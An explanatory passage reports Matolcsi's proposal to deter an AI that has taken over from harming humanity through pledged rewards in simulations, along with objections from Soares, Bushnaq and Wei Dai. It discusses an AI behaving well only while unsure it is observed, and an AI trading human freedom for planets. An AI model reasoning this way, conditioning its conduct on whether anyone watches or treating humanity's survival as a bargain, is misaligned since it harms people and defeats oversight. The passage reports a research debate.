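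An AI that had just taken over our world could not rule out that it was in such a simulation. Sparing the Earth would lose it one planet if its world was real and gain it ten if its world was simulated. If it wanted as many planets as possible, it should spare the Earth as long as it thought it had at least a 1 in 11 chance of being in one of Matolcsi's simulations.

A more advanced AI might be able to tell whether its world was simulated, so an AI that behaved well only while it was unsure could become dangerous later. Matolcsi would therefore reward only an AI that altered itself, while still unsure, so that it could never harm humanity. It would then keep its word even after it became sure that nobody was watching.

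Soares had argued against earlier versions of this idea, writing that simulated AIs may well exist somewhere, but that there is no particular reason to think anyone rewards them for being kind to humans. Matolcsi replies that descendants of humanity are among the most likely to simulate this moment in history. Matolcsi published the proposal partly so that a future AI would find it.

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares asked whether the survivors would have enough to trade. Some physicists think the world constantly splits into branches in which different things happen. If humanity fails in nearly all of them, the few successful branches would have to buy the safety of a huge number of failed ones. Soares calculated that if success depended on 75 coincidences, each with even odds, everything the survivors had would not buy even one star for the rest. If it depended on 30, about one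 branch in a billion would succeed, and by the same arithmetic the survivors could buy about 35 trillion stars. Soares and Matolcsi therefore disagree largely about how close humanity is to success, and Matolcsi thinks the outcome is much less settled than Soares does.

Lucius Bushnaq objected that the AI could run simulations too. After taking over, it could simulate many worlds in which young AIs could ignore humanity without losing anything. A young AI would then be more likely to be in one of those worlds than in one of Matolcsi's simulations. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources, while providing rewards takes many. Some humans would give up many planets to save the Earth, and an AI that only wanted more planets would not give up more than they would.

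The commenter Wei Dai pointed out that people today cannot bind their descendants to hand over ten planets, since those descendants will already be safe and may find better uses for them. Wei Dai compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi conceded that such a pledge cannot bind anyone but expected people to honour it if the sacrifice was small enough. The AI would thus have no guarantee that its unseen audience would reward it, just as its subjects have no guarantee that it will keep its word.

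The audience might also not care whether the AI let communities leave with their property. Matolcsi offers the full ten planets for leaving people free and alone on Earth, and would still give two if only part of humanity survived in freedom, so an AI that seized every departing ship but spared the crews might still hope for a reward.
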